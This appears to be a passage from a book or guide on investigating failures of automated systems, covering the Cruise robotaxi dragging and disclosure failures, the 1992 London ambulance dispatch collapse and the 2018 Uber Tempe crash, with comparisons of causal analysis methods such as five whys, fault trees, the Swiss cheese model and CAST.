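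The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the position. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time.

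Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. An investigator who looked only at error messages from before the crash would have learned very little. The explanation came from the tracked objects, the map, the collision classification and the wheel data.

Experts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable". Cruise left out this uncertainty in its own post about the reports, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reads Exponent's own braking data as showing that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked when the woman landed, about 21.5 feet ahead of it and 0.78 seconds before impact.

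A rough calculation supports Koopman, though with little margin. At 18.4 mph a car covers 27 feet a second, and very hard braking on a dry road would stop it in about 14 feet. That leaves about 7 feet, or a quarter of a second, for the software and brakes to respond. Few human drivers could react that fast. Koopman also points to earlier chances to slow down. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether they would collide.

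### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Several people had evidence of the dragging that night. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. At the scene, a contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos, some showing a trail of blood. He had instructions to bring his phone to the office instead of uploading the files as usual. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The files reached the company's database by 2:23 a.m., nearly five hours after the crash.

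The police could have impounded the car, but they let Cruise take it away in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify staff until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then an engineer had used the remote assistance data to work out what had happened, and had told colleagues in a chat channel at 3:45. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first meeting with officials that morning.

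| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | How the audience learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended at about the moment of impact, and a statement that the car had stopped at once | A local politician told Forbes, which published it on 6 October |
| NHTSA, the US road safety regulator | A video that kept freezing, with no mention of the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
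| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video whose content the two sides dispute, with no mention of the dragging | Another government agency told it |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times | They saw it and asked, and Cruise confirmed it |
| California's utilities commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |

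Cruise's staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself", and then answer questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue". The connection kept failing during the meeting, and according to at least two participants, the presenter paused the video after the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Nobody told the regulators what they had missed. NHTSA also requires a written account of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise omitted the dragging from the reports it filed on 3 and 10 October and first included it on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

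The DMV maintains that the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Cruise had the presenter's computer examined but could not establish which version he had played. An email sent right after the meeting, with the video attached and a sentence describing the dragging, would have prevented the dispute.

### What each failure cost

The technical failure caused the woman further injuries beyond those from the first two impacts, though neither firm tried to measure how much the dragging added. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to install an update that it said would have kept the car stationary after this collision. Investigators need the crash data to test such a claim, which is another reason to save the data before a repair.

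Cruise's failure to disclose harmed the company more directly. On 24 October the DMV suspended its driverless permits. Eleven employees who had been involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff in December. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay fines of $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete disclosures. That November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

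Koopman argues that the disclosure failure, more than the crash, forced Cruise to stop operating. He is probably right, but the two are hard to separate completely. The DMV cited both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to mention it as grounds for the suspension. NHTSA had also opened an investigation covering four incidents with pedestrians, so Cruise would still have faced questions about its software if it had been fully open. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing its cost and growing competition.

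### Who should investigate

Cruise's own engineers investigated first. By early afternoon on the day after the crash, they had charted the car's movements and explained the dragging to senior managers. They also asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Good analysis by an operator's engineers achieves little if the same managers decide both whether to act on it and whom to tell.

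A hired firm is somewhat independent and has more time. Over three months, Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It was willing to criticize a client, blaming poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But the client decides what the firm examines. Quinn Emanuel's brief excluded the safety of the cars, and it interviewed no regulators. Cruise and GM were both its clients, and Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that it wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that they were complete. Even the car's software version is redacted in the public copy of Exponent's report.

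The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, also could not compel anyone to talk. It learned of the two remote contractors who had described the crash, but only after the December layoffs. One refused an interview and the other never replied. Witnesses, like logs, are easier to secure in the first days. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise made its admission to federal prosecutors. The firm had called its findings provisional, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a company's own inquiry as conclusive.

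An independent body with legal powers can demand evidence that a company would prefer to withhold. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the 2018 Tempe crash, can issue subpoenas for records and testimony. It lets a manufacturer's engineers take part because they understand the product, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. It can recommend changes but cannot impose fines, so it has less reason than a prosecutor to look for someone to punish. Its investigations often take a year or more, and it covers transport, so it would not normally investigate a bad decision by ambulance dispatch software. In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body could investigate such a case as a patient safety issue.

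Companies object that openness invites lawsuits. If an engineer writes that the software should have kept the car stationary, the note could help a claimant win damages, so lawyers have reason to discourage such notes. One way round this is to hire a law firm, because legal privilege can keep its advice confidential. Quinn Emanuel's report is marked as privileged, but the public can read it because Cruise released it. A judge at the utilities commission had ordered the company to attach it to a settlement filing.

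Some legislatures have dealt with the objection by limiting the use of safety investigations in court. US law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident. English law restricts disclosure of what witnesses tell the health investigators, though the High Court can order it. An injured person can still seek the underlying logs and recordings through the courts and hire an expert to interpret them. The protections cover only official investigations, so an operator can't obtain them by calling its own review a safety investigation.

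Cruise's losses suggest that withholding evidence can cost a company more than a lawsuit would. But Cruise was found out, and companies that withheld evidence successfully don't appear in the record. A service that buys dispatch software can use its contract to avoid depending on the supplier's goodwill. The contract can require the supplier to keep old model versions for a fixed period, hand over logs on request and let an outside investigator run the saved model on inputs of the investigator's choice. If the supplier considers the model a trade secret, the tests can take place on its premises, and a hash from the day of the incident can confirm that the model is the same one.

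## Reconstructing what happened: the London ambulance failure of 1992

Once investigators have secured the logs and recordings, they can work out what happened and in what order. London's ambulance failure of October 1992 is a good example because the first explanations were mostly wrong. Within days, managers and ministers blamed an exceptional number of calls, and Watts and Mackinnon (1992) reported in *Software failure 'may be behind ambulance crisis'* that computer specialists doubted the software's design and backup. The inquiry that South West Thames Regional Health Authority commissioned found that demand had been close to normal and that, on the first two days, the computer had not broken down.

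The service was then the largest in the world, with 305 emergency ambulances and 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Early accounts of the failure disagreed on how late ambulances had arrived. Mackinnon and Goodwin (1992), in *Ambulance chief quits after patients die in computer failure*, reported delays of up to three hours, while Watts and Mackinnon, in the same newspaper a day later, reported delays of up to 11 hours. The union Nupe said that as many as 20 patients might have died, a claim the inquiry team left to the coroners.

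### What changed on the morning of 26 October

The service had used parts of the new dispatch software since January 1992. Call-takers typed in each call, and a printer produced a paper copy. Allocators still chose the ambulances. The software often had the wrong position or status for a vehicle, but an allocator could correct the record or ignore the software's proposal.

At 07:00 on Monday 26 October, managers switched to the fully automatic method that the designers had planned.

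| | Before | From 07:00 on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Paper copies of calls, and a box of notes on each vehicle | Screens only |
| Area | Three divisions, each with its own allocator | All of London as one operation |
| Choice of ambulance | Allocators could override the software | Staff used only the software's proposals |
| Who could assign one | Allocators | Some call-takers as well, if the nearest ambulance was less than 11 minutes away |
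| Control room | Allocator, radio operator and despatcher worked together | A new layout, with allocators apart from the radio operators and from the staff who corrected errors |

Mackinnon and Goodwin give the time of the switch as 3 a.m. Perhaps technicians changed the system over at 3 a.m. and the day shift began using it at 7 a.m., but an investigator should keep both times on the timeline until a log entry settles the matter. The difference matters little in this case, because the newspaper and the inquiry both report that the trouble grew as the morning got busier.

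The inquiry team found that nobody had made a relevant change to the software in the weeks before the failure. The same program had run for months, with plenty of problems, while staff corrected its mistakes, and it failed within hours once they no longer could. An investigator would therefore look first at what the staff had been doing before that morning. The managers had changed everything in the table at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. If they had removed the paper in one division and left the other two alone, they would have learned more and put fewer patients at risk.

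### How the errors fed on each other

The software's records of each ambulance's location and availability could go wrong in many ways. The radio system had black spots, and its channels became overloaded when a new shift logged on. Crews dealing with a difficult case forgot to press a status button, or pressed the buttons in the wrong order. Some took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. For months, a mistake in a formula had left the software unable to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

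Early on Monday there were few calls, and staff could cope with these errors. As the calls increased, the errors began to cause more errors:

1. An ambulance's record becomes wrong. For example, a crew finishes a job, but the signal gets lost and the computer still lists them as busy.
2. The software leaves that ambulance out of its search. It proposes one that is further away, or it sends a second ambulance to a call that already has one.
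3. The software produces an exception message, which asks staff to sort out something that doesn't match its records. It also puts some calls that already have an ambulance back on the waiting list, because the crew's status reports did not arrive in the expected order.
4. Messages and waiting calls pile up faster than staff can deal with them. The older ones scroll off the top of the screen, where staff easily miss them. Messages that nobody has dealt with generate further messages.
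5. The long lists slow the computer down. So does the shortage of nearby ambulances, because the software needs more processing time to work out journeys from further away.
6. Staff take longer to assign each ambulance, and patients wait longer.
7. Callers ring again to ask where the ambulance is. There are too few call-takers, so people with new emergencies wait longer for an answer.
8. Crews get frustrated by the long journeys and by the reaction of the public when they arrive late. Some press the buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which creates more wrong records.

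This can be drawn as a diagram with "wrong vehicle records" in the middle. On the left, arrows run from there to "wrong ambulance sent", then to "late arrival", then to "frustrated crews", and back to the middle. On the right, arrows run from the middle to "messages and waiting calls", then to "slow computer", and on to "late arrival". An arrow also loops from the messages box back to itself, because old messages produced new ones, and another runs from it to the middle, because each unanswered message could leave a record uncorrected. A last set of arrows runs from "late arrival" to "repeat calls", then to "slow answering", and back to "late arrival".

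Any closed loop in the diagram is a process that can keep growing without a new outside cause, so the service could get steadily worse on a day when nothing unusual had happened in London.

Some of what staff did, including their attempts to help, made things worse. When an allocator clicked on an ambulance, it became unavailable to everyone else, so an allocator who spent several minutes trying to reach a crew held back a vehicle that another patient might need. Staff told the inquiry team that one allocator was assigning ambulances without sending them. At one point somebody cleared the whole queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more calls without an ambulance.

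Staff were also told to talk to crews by radio as little as possible. This freed up the channels, so more of the computer's instructions reached the ambulances. But two crews heading to the same address now had no easy way to find out and tell the control room. A manager who watched only the share of instructions delivered would have thought the service was improving.

The inquiry team's account is convincing because it explains many symptoms together, including seemingly unrelated ones like the slow computer and the angry crews. The measurements behind it are weaker. The team gave no hourly count of wrong records or exception messages, and it relied partly on hearsay for the slowness because it never saw the system under a full load. With good logs, an investigator could now track, hour by hour, how many vehicles had the wrong recorded status, how many messages were waiting, and how many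 minutes ambulances took to arrive. If the account is right, the wrong records should increase before the delays do. If the delays came first, something else started the process. Formal methods of causal analysis have stricter rules for drawing an arrow from a cause to an effect, but even an informal diagram shows which records to check.

### Testing the claim that demand was exceptional

Two days after the launch, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told the House of Commons that there had been "a dramatic increase in calls" (Hansard, 1992). Mackinnon and Goodwin report that the service's management also blamed an extraordinary level of calls. People in the control room had good reason to believe this, since the phones had hardly stopped ringing.

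The inquiry team used the service's records to check the explanation that demand had been exceptional. On both days, the service carried fewer emergency patients than the daily average for October.

The number of phone calls was harder to interpret, because someone who rings three times about one patient adds three calls but only one emergency. The team therefore replaced the repeat calls made on those days with the number that the same emergencies would have produced on an average day. Suppose that 1,000 emergencies normally lead to 1,500 calls, and one day the service gets 1,900 calls about 1,060 separate emergencies. Those emergencies would normally have led to 1,590 calls, so the other 310 are extra repeat calls. Demand has risen by 6 percent, although the number of calls has risen by 27 percent.

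Those numbers are invented, except for the result. After its adjustment, the inquiry team found that calls were 6 percent above the October average. Even without the adjustment, the total was within the range expected on 95 days out of 100.

On 26 October, the average wait for a call to be answered rose to about 10 minutes, and the share of patients reached in under 15 minutes was well below the month's average. Demand was normal but service was very poor, which suggests that the cause lay inside the service and that the delays led to the extra calls.

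However, the failure itself could have lowered the number of patients carried, because some people gave up waiting and went to hospital by car. A very busy day on which many callers gave up might therefore look like a quiet one. The adjusted number of calls is less affected, since people usually rang before they gave up, so the two measures support each other. An hourly comparison would have been an even better test, because if demand had caused the delays, the number of new emergencies should have risen before the delays began.

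Even if demand had been far above average, as the managers claimed, that would not have fully explained the failure, because an emergency service has to expect busy days. Tom Anderson, a director of a software reliability centre in Newcastle, told Watts and Mackinnon that an overloaded system should switch to a fallback.

When the inquiry's report came out in February 1993, Bottomley told the Commons that her earlier explanation was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993). She blamed the information she had been given, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*. By then the wrong explanation had gone uncorrected for almost four months, although the service's records could have disproved it within days.

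The same method works for other convenient explanations. An operator whose routing software sends ambulances along slow roads may blame heavy traffic. If traffic was the cause, other vehicles on the same roads should have been slow at the same times, and ambulances taking different routes between the same places should have been delayed too. The investigator should compare the day with a range of ordinary days, not just their average, and prefer measures that the failure could not have changed.

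### Why a search for a bug would have missed the cause

The inquiry team concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer system "did what it had been designed to do", even though the software had many known faults. By the morning of the launch, people working on the project had filed 1,513 problem reports, and 81 were still open. The service graded each problem from 1, the most serious, to 4. Two of the open reports were in class 2, meaning the system would not work in real use until someone fixed the fault. Another 44 were in class 3, for faults that would give patients a poorer service, and 35 were minor.

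One of the two class 2 faults was in how the software displayed multiple reports of an incident. The other made the software misread the status messages that crews sent from their vehicles, which directly caused wrong records. The allocation program also sometimes failed to find the nearest free ambulance. Software faults clearly contributed to the failure.

Fixing all 81 issues before the launch would not have removed the radio black spots, kept crews from forgetting to press buttons during difficult cases, or stopped some of them from swapping vehicles. The inquiry team believed that most of the wrong choices came from wrong information about the vehicles, not from errors in the program that chose between them. An engineer who reran the program on that Monday's vehicle records would have got the same ambulances, and could have truthfully reported that the program was working as specified.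 Rerunning a learned model on wrong inputs would likewise fail to show that the inputs were wrong.

The fault was in the specification, which required almost perfect information at all times. Nobody in London could provide that, and the launch removed the people who had been compensating for the gaps. Investigators would not find this problem by checking the code for mistakes.

The inquiry team's phrase is a little generous to the software, since screens froze and the computer became very slow, and is best read as meaning that no single malfunction caused the collapse. Accounts also differ somewhat on the equipment that tracked the vehicles. A later case study from the Royal Academy of Engineering lists poor design of the location reporting as one of the causes, along with a limited understanding of how the whole system would behave. The inquiry team thought that the tracking equipment was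 probably as reliable as such equipment could be in a city, and that the dispatch software should have been able to handle an occasional wrong position. A service that accepted the Academy's view might spend its money on better tracking, but on the inquiry team's view it would still need software and staff that could cope with errors.

### The crash of 4 November

On the afternoon of Tuesday 27 October, the service went back to its earlier method, in which staff took calls on the computer and chose the ambulances themselves. This worked reasonably well for a week. Then, shortly after 2 a.m. on Wednesday 4 November, the computer slowed and stopped.

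The computer was slow at 2 a.m. every night because it was doing routine maintenance, so staff may not have been concerned by the slowdown at first. When their screens locked, they restarted their workstations, as the software company, Systems Options, had taught them to, but this didn't help. They listened to recordings of recent calls to make sure none had been lost, and then switched to paper, radio and telephone. It was a quiet time of night, so there was little disruption.

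This time there was a bug. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had mistakenly left some code in the system. Each time the service sent out an ambulance, this code used a little of the central server's memory and never released it, until the server ran out. Restarting the workstations could not help because it did not free memory on the server.

The inquiry team blamed carelessness and poor checking of changes, but thought that ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the fault. That is true of short tests, but a test lasting several weeks or a daily record of the server's free memory might have revealed it. Intrado's 911 hub failed in a similar way in 2014, when a counter that had been rising for a long time reached its limit.

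A second server was supposed to take over if the first one failed, but Systems Options had set up this fallback only for the paperless system. The service had added the printers in January as a temporary measure, so that it would have something to show on the original launch date, and nobody had extended the fallback to cover them. The fallback might have worked if the server had crashed on 26 October, when the service was running without paper. There is no record that anyone had tested it with or without the printers. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes the several layers of plans that the service had by then for losing its computers.

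Engineers are trained to investigate failures like the November crash, which happened at a definite moment, when the server's memory was full, and could be explained by a piece of code. That code does not explain the October failure, although an investigator who had just found it might think so. The wrong vehicle records would have caused trouble even on a server with unlimited memory.

If the programmer made the mistake three weeks before 4 November, the faulty code was already running on 26 October. The inquiry team did not connect it with the slowness that day. The connection may well be weak, because most of the processing took place on the workstations, not the server. But a server can slow down before its memory runs out completely, so an investigator with access to the machine would want to check how much memory was free that Monday.

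McGrath notes in *The Golden Circle* that the system was in service for less than two weeks. The fully automatic version had lasted about a day and a half.

### Buying the system and setting the date

The inquiry team went back two years, through tenders, minutes and letters, because a reconstruction that began on the morning of the launch could not have explained why the service launched a system with 46 known faults that were more than minor.

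In autumn 1990 the service abandoned an earlier attempt at dispatch software, which had failed its load tests. The consultants Arthur Andersen reported that a ready-made replacement would take 19 months and cost £1.5 million, and that a custom system would take considerably longer and cost more. The director in charge of the project never saw their report. The service chose a custom system, signed the main contract in August 1991 and demanded the complete system by 8 January 1992, about five months later.

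Most of the interested companies said that the deadline worried them. The service told them that it was not negotiable, and no company that asked for more time made the shortlist. The service chose a bid of £937,463, about £700,000 below the next one, from a group that included Systems Options, a small software company. The bid included only £35,000 for writing the dispatch software, which suggests that the company had not understood how difficult the job was. The inquiry team found no evidence in the papers that anyone had asked why the bid was so low.

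A contractor and a career ambulance man did most of the technical evaluation. The ambulance man had no professional computing experience and knew that the service planned to replace him. Systems Options had worked for emergency services before, but only on administrative software. A fire service that had used Systems Options wrote that the company's staff were overstretched. The letter arrived four days before the ambulance service's board approved the purchase, but the board members said that nobody had told them about it.

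The service had nevertheless followed the purchasing rules, which required an open tender and acceptance of the lowest bid unless there were "good and sufficient reasons to the contrary". An investigator who only checked for broken rules would have found nothing wrong, but the rules were part of the problem because they contained a lot about price and very little about quality.

Systems Options also does not deserve all the blame. The company had been reluctant to bid and even more reluctant to lead the project. Its programmers delivered work late and sometimes changed the software to please individual users without telling the project team. But the inquiry team believed that no software company could have built a working system in the time allowed.

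The launch date slipped by nine months, but the system still was not properly tested. Engineers tested parts of it separately, and the software kept changing. Two days after the November crash, a health minister, Tom Sackville, told Parliament in a written answer that the parts had been tested on dummy data and that the project had followed PRINCE, a standard project management method (Hansard (1992)). The inquiry team found that nobody on the project had experience with PRINCE and that they had not applied it properly. Sackville was right that the parts had been tested, but testing each one alone could not have revealed how they would affect each other. On 26 October, errors passed from the radio to the vehicle records, then to the staff's screens and on to the crews.

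The team thought engineers could have tested the complete system better by feeding it a realistic number of lost signals and wrong positions and watching what happened. Nobody had calculated whether the radio network could carry the extra traffic. A memo from December 1991 planned a review of the network's capacity for after the launch.

Several people raised concerns. A review in March 1992 called for tests of the communications under full load, but the board that had asked for the review never received it. The chief executive wrote to the regional authority that there was "no evidence to suggest" that the finished software would be unreliable. Without a full test, there could be little evidence either way, and the inquiry team pointed out that this was weak assurance for a system that lives depend on.

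The managers were under heavy pressure. The service had reached 85 percent of emergencies within 14 minutes in 1987–88 but only 64 percent in 1991–92, according to Sackville's figures. Managers believed that the new software would do more than anything else to reverse the decline. Many staff thought they could lose their jobs for challenging a deadline. The inquiry team accepted that senior managers had done their best and that some of the problems were easier to see afterwards. The 46 faults were not among those problems, because the service had graded them itself before the launch.

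### Training, distrust and the charge of misuse

Most of the training took place well before the original launch date in January. By October, staff had forgotten some of it and the software had changed. The courses varied in quality. Control room staff and ambulance crews trained separately, so neither group learned how a missed button press or a late instruction affected the other.

Months of frozen screens and lost messages had also destroyed trust in the system, and the inquiry team found that staff expected it to fail. Crews disliked being sent further and further from their home station, into areas they did not know. They had also lost much of their voice contact with the control room, which might have cleared up some misunderstandings.

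Managers repeatedly said that the vehicle records were wrong because some crews were misusing the system on purpose. Bottomley told the Commons that crews "must press the buttons at the right moment" (Hansard). The suspicion had some basis, since relations between managers and unions were very bad after a long pay dispute and there were signs that crews had damaged tracking equipment.

The inquiry team took the charge of deliberate misuse seriously but found no direct evidence for it. It thought a small amount of misuse was likely, but probably no bigger a problem than the faulty transmissions. The supplier of the tracking equipment said it had met just as much resistance elsewhere. The team believed misuse could have been only one of many contributing factors, and that the system would probably have failed even with good industrial relations.

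Part of the difficulty was that the control room could not tell why an ambulance's status was wrong. If a crew refused to press a button, forgot to press it, or pressed it in a radio black spot, the screen showed the same wrong status. Sometimes the terminal in the ambulance showed the crew as free while the control room's screen showed a different status.

Managers could have tested their suspicion much as the inquiry team tested the claim about demand. Lost signals should have been most common in certain streets and at shift changes, when the radio channels were busiest, while deliberate misuse should have been concentrated among certain crews or stations, wherever they drove. If the terminals had kept their own record of each button press, an investigator could have compared it with the control room's log to find reports that crews had sent but the computer had never received.

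## Finding out why it happened: methods of causal analysis

Investigators have to decide which events in a timeline to call causes, and their choice depends partly on their method. The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, is a good case for comparing methods because the record of the crash is unusually complete.

### The crash, second by second

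Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The times and speeds below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

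| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down. |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg. The software labels her a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | 45 | The label changes to "other", meaning an unknown object. The software assumes she is standing still. |
| 4.2 | 45 | The label changes back to vehicle. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | The label switches several times between vehicle and "other". |
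| 2.6 | 45 | The label changes to bicycle. |
| 1.5 | 44 | The label changes to "other". She is now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43 | The label changes to bicycle. The software can no longer steer around her and recognises an emergency. A one-second pause begins. |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | 41 | The pause ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually. |
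| 0.02 | 39 | The operator starts to steer left. |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. For more than four seconds, it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path.

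Uber had added the pause because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late by then, so the software did not brake hard.

A rough calculation suggests that removing the pause alone would have changed little, because Uber had also limited how fast the braking force could build up. Under that limit, braking from the moment the software detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which most pedestrians survive.

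The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators record unusual events, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with this system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting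 it.

Uber's testing unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

### Five whys

Toyota made this method famous. An analyst asks why something happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues for about five rounds. For Tempe, the result might be:

1. Why did the car hit Herzberg? The operator did not brake in time.
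2. Why not? She was watching a show on her phone.
3. Why did nobody stop her? Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the camera that faced her.
4. Why not? Nobody had the specific job of checking whether the unit's safety rules worked.
5. Why not? The unit had no safety plan.

Another analyst could answer the first question by saying that the software recognised the danger too late. That chain would lead to the discarded tracking record, and then to engineers who had not allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. The answers in both chains are true. An analyst who stopped at the second answer in the first chain would recommend firing the operator, while one who followed the software would recommend rewriting it. The analyst largely chooses where a chain of events begins and ends, a problem that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, discusses in *Engineering a Safer World*.

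Alan Card (2017), in *The Problem with '5 Whys'*, objects that the method leads people down a single path and treats the last answer as the best place to act. In Tempe, the last answer, the lack of a full safety management system, was the slowest to fix. Uber expected to need four to five years to put one in place, but it had the Volvo's own automatic braking working alongside its software within nine months.

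Five whys is still useful for a small, familiar problem, such as a vehicle terminal that keeps losing power. People who know the equipment can do it in an hour, mostly from memory. After a death, they should at least follow several chains of causes and check each answer against the records.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with the event that everyone wanted to avoid and works down to the conditions that could produce it. Under an AND gate, every condition must be present. Under an OR gate, one is enough. A small tree for Tempe might look like this:

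```
The car hits Herzberg
└─ AND
   ├─ She walks into the car's path
   ├─ Uber's software does not prevent the collision
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ It recognises the danger too late      [yes]
   │     └─ It recognises it in time but fails to act
   ├─ The Volvo's own braking does not prevent it
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ It is switched off                     [yes]
   │     └─ It is on but does not work well enough
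   └─ The operator does not prevent it
      └─ OR
         ├─ She is not watching the road           [yes]
         └─ She is watching but cannot stop in time
```

The tree shows possible remedies better than a single chain does, because blocking any one branch under the AND gate would have prevented the collision. It also shows what investigators have to rule out. For example, the operator's phone use matters much less if an attentive driver could not have stopped in time either.

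The evidence on that point is fairly good. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. At the braking strength police measured, it would have needed roughly 73 feet to stop, leaving the driver about 2.6 seconds to react. The NTSB's more cautious figure is 1.9 seconds. Herzberg is visible on the car's video for only the last two seconds, which would leave less than one second to react, but investigators who visited at night found the road much brighter than it looked on the video.

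Police also ran a visibility test, in which an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague from 637 feet away. Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2* criticises the test as unfair. An officer who is driving at 5 mph and knows what to look for is a poor substitute for a driver at 44 mph. But the NTSB's conclusion does not depend on the test, because it also analysed the sight lines and the street lighting.

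Engineers can add probabilities to a fault tree. Suppose that when someone walks into the car's path, the software, the factory braking and the operator each fail one time in 10. If these failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Switching off the factory braking raises the chance of a complete failure to one in 100. If the operator also gets bored because the software nearly always works, and so misses half of the emergencies, the chance rises to one in 20.

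Those numbers are invented, and Uber could not have estimated the real ones from its own record. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, the company recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its software driving, and none involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

The bigger weakness is that fault trees encourage analysts to look for something that broke. Leveson made this criticism in slides from 2011 that the Norwegian research institute SINTEF has published. In Tempe, the software reported no faults and followed its design throughout. An analyst can include a bad design decision in the tree, but has to think of it first. Which causes appear also depends on the choice of top event. The pause does not appear in this tree because it made no difference to whether the car hit Herzberg. It would appear if the top event were "the car hits her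 at 39 mph".

Fault trees work best for systems with known parts and known ways of failing, such as a backup power supply. A small tree takes a day or two, while a large one with probabilities can take weeks and needs failure data for every part. Sidhu and colleagues describe an attempt to speed this up for AI incidents by having a language model suggest causes from written reports. Someone would still have to check each one, since a plausible cause may have played no part in the incident.

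### Layers of defence

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot. Others are what Reason called latent conditions, which managers or designers may have created years earlier.

| Layer | Hole |
|---|---|
| Road design | Signs banned crossing, but a brick pattern on the median looked like a path |
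| Uber's software | It lost track of an object whenever the label changed |
| The Volvo's own braking | It was off |
| Operator | She was watching her phone |
| Second operator | Uber had removed this job about five months earlier |
| Camera facing the operator | Supervisors rarely reviewed the video |
| State oversight | Arizona did not review safety plans before testing |

With this model, an analyst notices defences that someone has removed. The missing second operator appears in neither the chain of five whys nor the fault tree, because the operator's absence was not an event on the night of the crash. The model is also easy to explain to managers, and a team can fill in a table like this in a few days if it has access to company policies as well as the vehicle's data.

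The model is misleading in showing the slices as separate, because a change to one can weaken another. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rare, so improving the software could have made the operator less likely to catch the failures that remained. The model fits the 1992 London dispatch failure even less well, because delays and wrong records made each other worse.

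### CAST

Leveson's own method for investigating accidents is called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Its starting point is a claim quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering* (2014): safety is a property of the whole system, and nobody can ensure it by making each component reliable. An analyst using CAST works in five steps:

1. Define the system, the harm and the hazard, and set out the events without assigning blame.
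2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication.
5. Recommend changes, and decide who will check that they work.

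In Tempe, the control structure runs from the federal and state governments to Uber's managers and engineers, then to the operator and the software, and finally to the car. The NTSB's report gives Uber's reasons for several decisions, but the reasons given here for the operator and the state are inferences from it.

| Controller | Decision | Why it may have seemed right | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
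| Operator | Watched a show while the car drove | She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving | A warning when she looked away |
| Uber's engineers | Paused emergency braking for a second | False alarms were a danger, and the operator could step in | Whether operators were watching the road |
| Uber's engineers | Let the Volvo's own braking switch off | Its radar could interfere with Uber's, and the brakes could not choose between two sets of commands | How much protection the car would lose |
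| Uber's managers | Replaced two operators with one | A new tablet made it easier to take notes, and Uber could test more cars | How well a lone operator paid attention |
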